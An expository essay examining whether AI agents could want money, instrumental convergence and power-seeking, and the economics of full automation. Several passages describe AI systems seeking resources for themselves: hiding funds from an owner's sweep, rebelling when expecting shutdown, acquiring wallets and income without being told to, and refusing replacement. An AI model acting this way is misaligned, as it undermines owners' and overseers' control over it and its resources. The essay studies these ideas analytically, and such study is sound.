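# Whether AI systems could want wealth, and who should own what automation produces

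## What it would mean for wealth to matter to a machine

Machines may come to do most of the work that people now do for a living. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, Patrick Francois (2019) asked his fellow economists who would own the machines in such a world and what ends the machines would pursue. He was considering the limiting case in which machines do every task better than people, including inventing better machines.

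Economists have argued about ownership for as long as there have been factories, but the question of what goals a machine might have is newer. A loom has no goals, so its owner takes everything it produces. Present AI systems choose among actions, so it makes sense to ask what goals those choices serve. Francois assumed that engineers would find fail-safes against "rogue machines", and worried instead that the objectives people give to machines would go out of date. Without that assumption, it is also possible that some machines would seek wealth for themselves.

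### Terms

Wealth is lasting command over resources, whether as money, property, energy or computing power. Income is what a party receives over a period, such as a month's wages or a year's rent. Consumption is using up goods and services to satisfy somebody's wants, as when a family eats a loaf of bread. Investment is using resources to have more later, as when a baker buys an oven. Accountants normally treat the electricity that runs a server as a cost of producing something else, rather than as consumption or investment.

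An artificial agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps towards an outcome, with little direction at each step. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) give the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent has to work out what to sell, whom to buy from and what to charge.

Motivation here means a disposition to choose actions expected to bring about some outcome. The behavioural test is whether the system finds another route to the outcome when the usual one is blocked, and whether it still pursues the outcome when that outcome has become worthless to whoever gave the order. A chess program passes a narrow version of this test, since it finds a new way to win when its opponent blocks the old one, but few people would infer that it enjoys winning. Neither passing nor failing the test settles whether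 a system is conscious.

Even in this thin sense, the motivation of a current system is hard to establish. Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which language models chose as if maximising expected utility, weighing the value of each outcome by its probability, but also work that disputes whether the models' preferences are stable. Their larger point is that a developer cannot specify everything it wants from a system in training, just as an employer cannot write a complete contract, and so, they conclude, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". The goal a developer intended is therefore weak evidence of the goal a system pursues.

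### What people want money for

People want money for consumption, security, status, and power over others, and as a means to their projects. People have these motives together, but a machine could have some without the others. Each motive has its own requirements.

A machine can need resources without wanting them, as a car needs petrol. To want wealth for consumption, it would have to prefer some use of resources to going without, and act on that preference even when nobody else gained from it.

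People save for security because they cannot insure against every future loss of income. For wealth to matter to a machine in this way, the machine would need a future it could lose, a tendency to act in ways that preserve that future, and a reserve that actually helps preserve it. Wealth could give the machine power over others only if their options depended on what it controls.

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) describe an experiment that bears on both. They placed six identical language-model agents in each simulated world for 25 days and gave each agent 38 units of "energy". Each day used 3 units and each call to the model used 0.08, so an idle agent would run out on the thirteenth day at the latest. New energy came only from three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. In most of the worlds, the agents elected one agent to decide who could attempt which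 puzzle. Agents could also give energy away, but the researchers prescribed no economic strategy.

In the 12 main worlds, the agents made 86 transfers. Thirty-four went to agents that could not otherwise have met the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients were still running after it. Zhang and Shang made energy symbolic in four further worlds, so balances were still displayed but an agent with nothing left carried on as before. Transfers fell to 1, from 41 in the matched worlds, and rescues fell from 12 to none. But the agents still competed for control of the work, with 89 contested elections and 36 promises of access to puzzles.

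So how the agents used energy depended on what it did for them. In a separate set of worlds, deleting the instruction to survive barely changed the rescues. The agents seem to have been responding more to real stakes than to dramatic wording. The continuing elections are harder to interpret. They might show an interest in control for its own sake, or a habit, picked up from human writing, of competing for whatever the setting offers, and four worlds are too few to tell which.

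Wealth could matter to a machine for status only if others ranked the machine by its holdings and it was disposed to seek a higher rank. Wanting wealth for projects requires the least of the machine. Any goal that costs money to reach gives an agent a reason to acquire some, even if the agent has no stake in its own future and no interest in rank. Money is then an instrumental goal, pursued because it serves another goal, rather than a terminal goal, pursued for its own sake.

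### Handling money, earning it and wanting it

A supermarket cashier may take in thousands of pounds a day without becoming any richer. The draft guidance in the UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts Sector Accounts Chapters* (2025) defines the legal owner of an asset as the party entitled in law to claim its benefits. The cashier has no such entitlement to the money in the till. The cashier is also not its beneficial owner, the party entitled to enjoy an asset rather than merely handle it. Most software that moves money today likewise owns it in neither sense.

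Now suppose the shop trains its cashiers to sell extended warranties that customers do not need. The cashiers are still not taking anything, but they now serve the shop at the customers' expense. An AI agent trained to earn money for its provider, the company that supplies it, is in a similar position.

A cashier who pockets notes from the till is pursuing a private goal. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, distinguishes such employees from those who act for the firm, and applies the same distinction to AI agents. It also notes that some wrongdoers are merely following an odd reading of their manager's orders. That possibility matters a good deal with machines, because an agent that accumulates money after misunderstanding an instruction looks much like one that wants money when seen from the outside.

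What makes a goal an agent's "own" is open to dispute, because every goal in a trained system came from somewhere. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous if nobody retains authority over how it pursues its goals, regardless of where those goals came from. If an owner can still revoke or override them, the agent is a delegate. This is a useful test of control, but it doesn't quite capture wanting, because an agent could divert funds to a purpose nobody gave it while its owner still had the power to stop it. A better test of whether an agent wants wealth is whether it would keep acquiring resources after doing so had stopped serving the person or company behind it.

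### Payment minus cost

Economists have a ready-made model of an agent that cares about money. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) apply it to AI. Utility, the quantity that the agent acts to make as large as possible, is the user's payment less the agent's cost of doing the work:

utility = payment − cost

The model predicts that under a flat subscription the agent gains by skimping, because the payment does not vary with quality. If the user pays by the token, the small unit of text by which providers measure use, the agent gains by being wordy. The remedy is a contract that ties payment to results. In one experiment that Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe, a service could send a request to any of three AI models with different costs, and the user could not see which it had used. The best contract paid 3 cents for a long answer. It put short answers through a costlier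 inspection and paid 47 cents for those that passed. The user did 14 per cent better under this contract than under the best simpler scheme.

But the 47 cents goes to a company. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen grant that their assumption rests partly on conflating agents with their providers, and they suggest that agents may come to share a provider's goals by design or through training. As evidence, they cite the decline in performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on complex engineering work. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to letting the model decide how long to think and setting the default level of effort to medium. Both were company decisions about how much computing a product should use, and they do not show that the model had come to prefer using less. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen also concede in the same chapter that it is less clear how AI agents respond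 to incentives than how human workers do.

The model works well for the provider and its product taken together, but it is very weak evidence that a machine wants money.

### A trader, a shopper and an agent with bills to pay

Consider a program that trades shares for an investment fund. If it follows fixed rules, it handles the fund's money and that is all. If the fund trained it on profit, its choices will track profit, and it earns for the fund. Suppose the fund sweeps the account clean every night. A program with no interest in keeping wealth will trade the next morning exactly as it would have done anyway. One that began to hide balances from the sweep would be showing something new. (A program could also care only about the number used to score it, in which case a false ledger would do as well as a full account. Researchers call such a system a reward-seeker.)

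A shopping assistant is harder to classify because different kinds of failure can produce the same bill. *The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, describes the demand for such agents as derived demand, meaning that people want the assistant for what it helps them buy, such as a gas grill. The user may describe the grill badly, or the assistant may misread a good description. Either mistake can lead to the wrong purchase without any competing interest being involved. If the purchases consistently favour shops that pay the provider a commission, the provider's income is the likelier explanation. There would be reason to suspect that the assistant had a goal of its own only if money was diverted to something it controlled, such as an account or extra computing time.

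The agent that pays for its own computing is the one most likely to mislead. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state the condition for it to break even:

expected revenue ≥ model calls + tools + cloud servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

In April 2026 they doubted that agents could meet it reliably, citing a 2.5 per cent success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects. By November Anthropic was reporting 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, so the revenue side has improved considerably.

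Thousands of agents already have to spend tokens to think or act. People create them on iLands, a platform that opened in July 2026 and issues its own tokens. Smith (2026), a journalist whom several of the agents had emailed for work, posted an account of the system by its founder, Kaixin Tang. By Tang's account, a thousand tokens represent about a dollar of computing, and new agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spend about 230 a day. That gives them roughly two to six weeks before they enter a recoverable dormancy called Deep Rest. Journalists and academics soon received dozens of requests for paid work. One agent, Pip, wrote to the philosopher Henry Shevlin that it had funds for about two and a half more months of "life". According to newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*, Pip then got a $20 job and another $50 for describing what it is like to be an AI agent. The outlet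 adds that none of this proves consciousness.

Smith's explanation was that the bots needed money to stay alive. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) quotes an apology in which Tang said a review had found no platform directive or human orchestration behind the emails. Even if both statements are true, the agents' motives remain unclear. The platform created the scarcity and, Inc. Russia reports, gives each agent its own goals. Users still buy about 80 per cent of the tokens. In the behavioural sense, Pip did act to raise its balance, but it is unclear whether it would have done so without a character and a setting that invited it to.

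In a plainer case, the security writer Bruce Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* reproduced a message from an agent whose operator had given it a wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to reach $10. The agent pursued money because its operator had explicitly set that goal, much as a chess program pursues checkmate.

OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* reports that in November 2026 a developer told several leading models that their user had died and that they needed nobody's permission. By his account, one of them, Gemini 4 Neon, checked the bank balance and the date its subscription would lapse, opened a cryptocurrency wallet, and won about $5 in online contests within 30 hours. This comes closer than iLands to an agent that wants resources for its own ends. But it was a single trial, on software the developer had written to let agents schedule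 their own work, and he had all but told the model to act on its own.

An agent that covers its own running costs doesn't necessarily keep the surplus. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a piece of speculative design, describes a hypothetical owner whose agent pays its own costs and sends over what is left every Friday. That agent may look self-sufficient, but it is earning money for its owner. Qu and colleagues compare three arrangements for agents that copy themselves. With a shared wallet, the developer can draw on everything the copies earn. With two wallets, each copy keeps a working balance and passes on part of the excess, as a kind of tax. With independent wallets, the developer gets nothing. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay developers to appear first, since developers have an incentive to build them.

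### Why the answer bears on distribution

If machines want nothing, whatever they earn ends up with some person, firm or government. People then compete with each other for it, which raises Francois's first question, about who owns the machines. He expected that contest to be severe, since the last generation of human inventors could claim everything their machines went on to produce.

If some machines do want resources, they compete with people for them. The electricity and computing power they hold for their own purposes are not available to anyone else, whether or not a court would recognise the machines as owners.

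Francois's own worry is an intermediate case. He imagined machines built in 2035 to maximise human welfare as people then understood it, with no weight given to animals. In his scenario, the public had come to care about animals as much as about itself by 2050. The machines would seek nothing for themselves, but they would still spend the economy's resources on an objective the public had given up.

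## Wanting money as a means to other goals

An agent that does not value money for its own sake may still have a use for it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop "drives", including one to acquire resources. By "drives" he meant tendencies that persist unless explicitly counteracted.

His example was a robot that wants only to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he listed the robot's uses for wealth. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it would play better if it could buy chess books and hire tutors. Since nothing in its goal counts against crime, it would also have a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

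The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the general idea in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. He argued that some means help with so many goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Researchers still build on his statement, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) does in analysing the human power to override machines.

Applied to wealth, the argument has four premises:

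1. The agent has a goal about the world.
2. It plans far enough ahead for resources gained now to help later.
3. Extra resources would make it likelier to reach the goal, or let it get further.
4. It can keep what it gets until it needs it, and can then use it.

If all four hold, the agent has a reason to acquire resources, but it may have stronger reasons not to. A chess robot that also cared about the law would still have a use for the bank's money, but it might not steal it.

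The premise that an agent's goals concern the world excludes an agent that cares only about its score, such as the chess robot in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), whose goal was to maximize its internal count of wins. The robot could raise that number without winning any games, though it might still want resources to protect the counter.

### Agents that escape the argument

A short-sighted agent may not bother to earn money even if money would serve its goal. Suppose that an agent loses 10 units of progress by spending a day earning money, and that the money then adds 3 units a day from the next day on. If the agent values each day's progress half as much as the previous day's, all the extra progress is worth 3 units to it, so it will not spend the day earning. If it values each day's progress nine-tenths as much as the previous day's, the extra progress is worth 27 units, so it will. But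 short-sightedness only removes the interest in slow returns, so a program that cares about nothing beyond this afternoon can still want money that it could spend this afternoon.

An agent with a bounded task may need only a fixed sum to complete it, but could use more money to become surer that it has succeeded. An agent that has to buy a £40 train ticket, for example, could pay someone to check the booking, then buy a ticket for a later train in case the railway cancels the first. Each precaution adds less than the one before, so even a small cost to the agent is enough to stop it at some point, but if the precautions cost it nothing, it has no reason to stop. A limit on the task therefore works best with a limit on the budget, or with a goal that counts spending as a loss.

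An agent that only follows instructions is a different case, because its goal is to do what somebody else wants. In *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, Yang and Zhai (2025) expect most agents to be of this type. The owner benefits from their work and controls their energy supply, maintenance and eventual retirement. Such an agent will seek money when its instructions require it, as Hadfield and Koh's retail agent would, and will hand over the proceeds to its owner.

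Whether an AI that follows instructions would want money depends largely on its exact goal. An agent that wants to carry out as many instructions as possible has a reason to build up a reserve for future ones, even if nobody asked it to, but an agent that wants to do only what its owner has authorised lacks that reason. Developers may intend the second goal but produce the first, since a system that finds the resources for a task will often score better in training than one that stops to ask permission.

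Then there are agents whose owners can take their holdings away. For them, the expected gain from acquiring something is roughly:

chance of still having it when needed × benefit − cost of getting it

If the benefit is 20 and the effort required is 5, trying is worthwhile when the agent has an even chance of keeping what it gets (an expected net gain of 5), but not when the chance is one in ten (an expected net loss of 3). A nightly sweep like the trading fund's reduces that chance to zero, so a program with a use for the money has a reason to spend or hide it beforehand. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, describes a more extreme case, in which an AI wants to make paperclips and expects humans to shut it down or modify it as soon as it starts. Such an AI has little to lose by rebelling. The threat of seizure makes openly held wealth less useful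 to an agent, but the agent still needs resources to achieve its goal.

### What one more unit is worth

How much an agent would risk for more wealth depends on how the wealth serves its goal. Suppose a machine wants as many paperclips as possible and each unit of wealth always buys one more. It will value wealth linearly, so the ten-thousandth unit is worth as much to it as the first. If paperclips become more expensive as the machine uses up the nearest steel, each further unit buys fewer of them and is worth less. If an agent's preference is satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources can fully or almost fully satisfy it, more wealth eventually becomes worth almost nothing to the agent.

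These differences matter when an agent must choose between a sure payment of 10 units and a 1 per cent chance of 10,000. The gamble has an expected value of 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 units. An agent that values wealth linearly will take the gamble, despite a 99 per cent chance of getting nothing.

Suppose an agent already has 1 unit and values the logarithm of its wealth, so every doubling is worth the same to it. The payment would raise its utility by ln 11 − ln 1, or about 2.40. The gamble would raise it by an average of 0.01 × (ln 10,001 − ln 1), or about 0.09, so the agent takes the payment. An agent that starts with nothing and is satisfied at 10 units also takes the payment, because the payment is certain to give it everything it wants and the gamble has only a 1% chance of doing so.

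| How the agent values wealth | Gain from a sure 10 | Average gain from a 1% chance of 10,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly | 10 | 100 | Gamble |
| By its logarithm, starting with 1 | 2.40 | 0.09 | Payment |
| By its logarithm, starting with 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.024 | Gamble |
| Fully satisfied at 10 | 1 | 0.01 | Payment |
| No use for less than 10,000 | 0 | 0.01 | Gamble |

(Each row has its own scale, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.)

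The logarithmic agent changes its choice when it starts with 1,000 units, because another 10 then hardly matters to it. The agent in the last row also has a satiable preference, but a sure 10 does nothing for it. For example, it might need to buy a single machine that costs 10,000. So a limited goal does not always make an agent cautious.

Forethought proposes training AI systems to have a valuation under which their attitude to a given gamble does not change as they get richer. Economists call it constant absolute risk aversion, and its formula is:

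u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is wealth and α sets the degree of caution. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of an agent with an α of 0.01 per dollar. That agent values a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing at about $38. By the same formula, it would swap a 1 per cent chance of $10,000 for about $1.

Utility under this formula can never exceed 1, and $394 already gives the agent 0.98. Forethought uses the formula to compare what it would take to buy off two AIs, each of which thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of seizing everything. An AI whose utility rises linearly with resources would want more than half the resources in the universe. The cautious AI would settle for a promise of about $394, even if it thought the promise had only a 51 per cent chance of being kept.

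Forethought warns against reading such curves as a measure of effort. They describe choices between gambles, and an agent could work just as hard for its thousandth dollar as for its first. The logarithmic agent always prefers more to less, so it will keep acquiring even as each unit adds less value, as long as the next unit is worth more than what the agent gives up for it.

Running costs can change how much risk an agent takes. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* models agents that have to stop when their resources run out. This threat can make them more cautious or more reckless, and can set them at odds with the person they work for, who does not face it. An agent that owes 10 units tonight has a strong reason to take the sure payment, even if it values wealth linearly, but if it owes 500, only the gamble could keep it running.

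### When money is worth holding

For most goals, money is useful only if somebody accepts it. An agent with £1,000 in an account can use it only if the account hasn't been frozen and someone who sells what the agent needs will deal with it. Electricity in a battery will run a server no matter who legally owns it, but a battery loses its charge and is harder to exchange for other things, such as chess lessons. An agent with a narrow technical goal might do better to hold energy or computing power, while one that does not yet know what it will need has more reason to hold money.

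Forethought suggests paying AIs in money because money serves many different goals, but also explains why an AI might doubt that it would ever get to spend it. Developers control nearly everything the AI sees, and people make fake offers to AIs, in tests and for other purposes. If a payment is due in ten years, society may no longer honour it by then.

Such doubts do not always make the money worthless. Suppose that the 10 units are only a promise, while the gamble would certainly pay out if it won. The logarithmic agent with 1 unit should still choose the promise if it sees a better than 4 per cent chance of getting the money (0.09 ÷ 2.40). The agent that is satisfied at 10 needs a chance of only a little over 1 per cent. Agents that value the first units of wealth highly and further units hardly at all can therefore accept a promise even when they strongly doubt it will be kept.

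*The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026, argues that an AI could want money as a means to other goals. A machine that wants paperclips could work, invest its wages and buy them. It could try to seize everything instead, but people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing, which leaves little to buy. The essay's example is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops before Lenin had to retreat from the policy.

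The essay concedes that this reasoning fails for a single AI that could overpower everybody and make whatever it needed. It would have no use for sellers. At the other extreme, an agent whose owner can empty its account at any time gains little by saving. Money is most useful to agents in between, which are secure enough to keep it but still depend on what others produce. (Whether owning property would also give such agents a reason to keep the peace is a separate question.)

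### How far the argument reaches

Several philosophers have recently argued that instrumental convergence is weaker than it looks. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an agent with randomly selected desires. He finds that rationality biases the agent towards certain kinds of choice, such as those that leave less to chance, but doesn't make it more likely than not to act to survive or acquire resources. He also points out that the thesis becomes trivially true if "power" just means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost.

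Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defence. He treats each position an agent could be in as a set of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The agent maximises expected utility and has random goals, meaning that every outcome is equally likely to be the one it wants. Tarsney proves that if one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely to choose the position with more lotteries. If that position widens the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will give something up or take some risk to get there.

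Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can widen an agent's options in this way, but he admits that this is quite idealised. Earning money takes time and usually means giving up something else.

He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving the others at one sixth each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, where it can certainly do so, to the second, where its chance is five in six. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is a half instead of a third. The first agent would spend its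 money on insurance and the second on a long shot, so nobody could predict how an agent would spend its money without knowing something about its goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to inferring what an agent will do from what would help it. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He distinguishes the claim that agents will pursue a means to their goals from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

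Thorstad also criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. The theorem is about the different ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among the states the agent could reach. At least as many of these shufflings favour keeping options open as favour closing them off. An agent cannot leave the shutdown state, so most shufflings favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

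Thorstad replies that one could replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent could count sheep forever. The same counting argument would then imply that most agents would choose to go there. More importantly, the number of ways to shuffle an agent's values is little evidence of which goals it is likely to have. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road and abhors robbing her. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one.

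This is a good objection to treating an AI's goals as random, but Tarsney does not claim that they are. The objection leaves open what goals training produces. Thorstad argues that systems trained on a large share of human writing understand why some means are unacceptable. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. That is decent evidence that the model understood the problem, but weaker evidence about how an agent would behave over weeks of work with money at stake. Forethought expects training to encourage systems to acquire resources, because many training tasks reward it. It also doubts that developers could easily remove the habit.

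The weaker claim is enough to answer whether machines would want wealth at all. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, and an agent with a long project and a way to keep its earnings has the same sort of reason to want an income, whether or not it would rob a bank to get one. How much it would want, and what it would do to get it, depends on its other values and its opportunities. Tarsney thinks convergence is most informative about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, because almost any goal would give them a reason to want that power. He expects it to have relatively little predictive value in a world of many competing powers, where grabbing more is dangerous and closes off other options.

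## Whether machines consume, and whether an economy needs human buyers

An AI agent that earns money will usually spend some of it on electricity and computing. This spending could be consumption, like a person's spending on food, or only a cost of production. The distinction matters to a popular argument that full automation would defeat itself, because machines would do all the work and nobody would have the money to buy what they made.

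### Why a server's electricity is a cost and a baker's lunch is not

In national accounts, statisticians assign each product to either intermediate or final use (van de Ven, 2022). Intermediate use covers what a business uses up in making something else, such as a bakery's flour. Final use includes final consumption and investment.

When an AI company runs a server, the electricity and routine repairs count as intermediate use. Chips that last several years count as investment, and the company spreads their cost over the years it uses them. All these expenses are ultimately costs of production, because the company pays them to produce something to sell.

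The baker's lunch serves much the same physical purpose as the server's electricity, since the baker could not work for long without food. The lunch counts as consumption because the baker belongs to a household. The European Union's regulation on national accounts, *(EU) No 549/2013* (2013), lists consumption as a main function of households and production as the main function of corporations. If a family buys electricity for a robot that cleans its home, that electricity is also final consumption, but the family is the consumer.

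The distinction prevents double counting. Say a power company sells £40 of electricity to an AI company, which uses it to sell £100 of tutoring to families. Final output is £100, because the price of the tutoring already includes the electricity. If statisticians reclassified the AI as a household that earns a £40 wage and spends it on electricity, final output would rise to £140, even though no more tutoring or electricity had been produced.

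The mathematician John von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, did the reverse and treated workers' necessities as inputs to production. (The economist Anton Korinek avoids the choice by speaking of "absorption", which covers whatever a person or machine uses to maintain, improve or multiply itself.)

### When machine spending would be consumption

A machine's spending would be real consumption only if it served one of the machine's own goals. Reclassifying the spending as consumption would not give the machine anything it wanted.

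An agent might earn £100 a month translating documents and spend it all on keeping itself running. Zhang and Shang's agents similarly had to pay for every day they stayed on. The translation agent may well run only to do that work, whereas a subsistence farmer, who also spends everything on staying alive, doesn't live in order to farm.

The agent's bills would look the same whether or not it runs only in order to translate, so finding out requires changing its circumstances. One could offer it a replacement that it knows will do the same translations equally well for £50. An agent that runs only in order to translate should accept. If it refuses, and keeps paying to run after its customers have moved to the replacement, its running costs begin to look like consumption.

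Suppose an agent that writes software spends £5 a month on recordings of whale song, which are useless to its work. The most likely explanation is a mistake, or a seller who has tricked it. But if it keeps buying the recordings after somebody has corrected the mistake, and takes on extra work to afford them, then it has a preference of its own and the recordings are consumption in the behavioural sense, whether or not it enjoys them. The national accounts would probably not show this consumption, because the £5 would appear among the owner's costs, like a director's holiday that a company has recorded as a business trip.

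Current AI agents mostly spend money on behalf of people and businesses. Tomar (2026), in *The Coming Era of Autonomous Economies*, reports that x402, a system through which software pays for data and other digital services, had handled more than 165 million transactions by April 2026.

The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff (2025), in *When AIs become consumers*, imagines AIs becoming a new population of consumers. But his AIs buy energy, memory, network access and processing power to do their jobs, which makes these purchases production costs. *Mathematical Analysis of Money in the Scope of Austerity* (2013) likewise suggests that factory robots could "consume" new arms, electricity, water and cleaning. Whether these purchases are called consumption or costs, the money goes to the companies that sell the goods and services.

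### The missing buyers

Former US labour secretary Robert Reich asks where consumer demand will come from as jobs disappear (*Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, 2026). Rushkoff raises the same problem, recalling that even Henry Ford understood his workers had to earn enough to buy a Ford.

In the full argument, machines take over most paid work and the people they replace find no other income. Businesses then lose the sales those people's wages paid for. The machines and their owners together do not buy enough to make up the difference, so products go unsold and automation ruins the firms that adopted it.

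Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, turn part of this into a formal model. Identical firms in one sector each decide how many workers to replace. To see how the model works, suppose that a worker earns £100 and an AI system can do the same job for £80. Workers spend half their income on the sector's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30 per cent of their wages from new work or benefits. Ignoring the cost of installing the system, the sums for each worker replaced are:

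- saving to the firm: £100 − £80 = £20
- sales lost to the whole sector: 0.5 × 0.7 × £100 = £35
- share of that loss borne by each of ten firms: £3.50

A firm that replaces a worker therefore gains £16.50, whatever its rivals do. But if all ten firms replace one worker each, each firm saves £20 and loses £35 in sales. A monopolist would bear the whole £35 and would keep the worker. In the model, firms automate more than is good for their owners even when they all foresee the damage, and the problem gets worse as the number of firms rises.

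This is a good reason to expect some sectors to automate too fast, but it doesn't show that a whole economy could run out of buyers. In the basic model, owners spend nothing on the sector's products, and the £80 paid for the AI system also leaves the sector. Whoever receives that £80 can spend it elsewhere. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that some excess automation remains even when owners spend part of their profits in the sector. But even if the firms in the example replaced every worker, the sector would keep 30 per cent of the workers' former spending, plus whatever buyers from outside the sector spent there.

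In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas worked through several models and concluded that advanced AI would probably not shrink the economy, because the conditions required are too unrealistic. In one of the models, wages collapse, people save less, and the stock of capital shrinks. The problem in that model is too little saving, whereas the missing-buyers argument is about too little spending.

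### An economy that buys from itself

Von Neumann had already described an economy that could grow without any consumers in the usual sense. He first presented his model at Princeton in 1932. In it, processes turn goods into other goods, and two goods may each be used to make the other. He assumed that doubling all the inputs to a process doubles its output, and that natural resources and labour are unlimited. He also assumed that all income above the workers' necessities goes back into production.

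The model has two main conditions. With α as the factor by which the economy grows each period and β as one plus the rate of interest, they are:

α × amount of each good used ≤ amount of it produced

β × value of each process's inputs ≥ value of its output

In von Neumann's model, a good's price is zero if the economy produces more of it than it can use, and nobody runs a process that would lose money. Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists, and that in every solution the economy grows at the rate of interest.

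An example with two goods, energy and machines, shows how this works. Assume that machines wear out after a year.

| | Energy used | Machines used | Output after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power stations | 20 | 5 | 120 energy |
| Machine factories | 80 | 5 | 12 machines |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 120 energy, 12 machines |

The economy began with 100 units of energy and 10 machines and now has 20 per cent more of each, or 120 units and 12 machines. To expand by 20 per cent, the power stations keep 24 units of energy and sell 96 to the factories. The factories keep 6 machines and sell 6 to the power stations. If a machine costs 16 units of energy, the 6 machines are worth 96 units, so the two industries can pay each other in full.

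Both industries also make the same rate of profit, 20 per cent, which equals the growth rate. The power stations used inputs worth 100 units of energy (20 + 5 × 16) and produced 120. The factories used inputs worth 160 (80 + 5 × 16) and produced machines worth 192. After ten years of growth at this rate, output is about six times as large, although no household has bought anything.

Technology limits growth here. If every plant produced 30 per cent less, the economy would shrink by 16 per cent a year even though it sold everything it made. The example shows that a lack of human customers need not stop such an economy from growing. It doesn't show that the growth could continue for ever, because von Neumann's assumption of unlimited natural resources is false over a long enough period.

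Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, likewise expect the main limit on growth in a fully automated economy to be physical capital, such as computing hardware and robots. They assume that households save enough to keep adding to that capital.

Some businesses could still fail because they lack customers. If a bakery's customers lose their wages, it cannot make up the lost sales by selling bread to a power station. A shift towards an economy of energy and machines could therefore ruin much of the retail trade even while total output grew.

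### What reinvestment is for

Owners normally take some of their profits to live on. In 1960 the economist Michio Morishima added this to von Neumann's model, along with wages that workers spend in full. HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption*, from a site on the history of economic thought, derives the result:

growth rate = profit rate × (1 − share of profit consumed)

Von Neumann's original result was that the growth rate equals the profit rate, which the HET Website calls the Golden Rule. In Morishima's version, the two are equal only if owners consume none of their profits.

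In the energy-and-machines example, the profit rate is 20 per cent and the inputs are worth 260 units of energy, so the first year's profit is 52. Owners might use their share of the energy to heat their homes. Starting with the same total value, in whatever mix of energy and machines suits each growth rate, they could consume the following:

| Share of profit consumed | Growth a year | Consumption in year 1 | Consumption in year 21 |
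|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter | 15% | 13 | 213 |
| Half | 10% | 26 | 175 |
| All | 0% | 52 | 52 |

Owners who consume a quarter of their profits consume much less at first than those who consume everything, but about four times as much in year 21, which is the usual reason to invest. If they reinvest everything forever, the economy grows fastest, but they never get anything from it.

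Production without human buyers is possible, but it is pointless for people unless somebody eventually consumes some of the output. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) takes this view and proposes that an economy with no human workers or managers should maximise the goods that people buy, weighted by their market prices. An engine that is built into a car, rather than sold to a consumer separately, does not count separately towards that total.

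The engine still has a value, and the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich showed how to calculate it. If the car sells for £20,000 and everything else in it costs £17,000, the carmaker breaks even by paying £3,000 for the engine. Under the best production plan, at such "shadow prices", every process in use breaks even and no idle process could make a profit. The engine's value comes entirely from the car, so by McAllester's standard an economy that made only energy and machines for its own use would achieve nothing, however large it grew.

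McAllester admits that this standard gives rich people more say than poor people, and suggests that it would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. A person with no money would have no say at all. This seems a better reason to worry about losing human buyers than what would happen to the firms that would have sold to them.

The problem might not show up in growth figures, because GDP includes investment and could rise sharply while people consumed very little. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell argues that GDP is a good guide when comparing countries today but a weak one when comparing possible technological futures. He writes that, given two random futures for 2046, we should often hope for the one in which GDP grew more slowly.

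### Who would choose it

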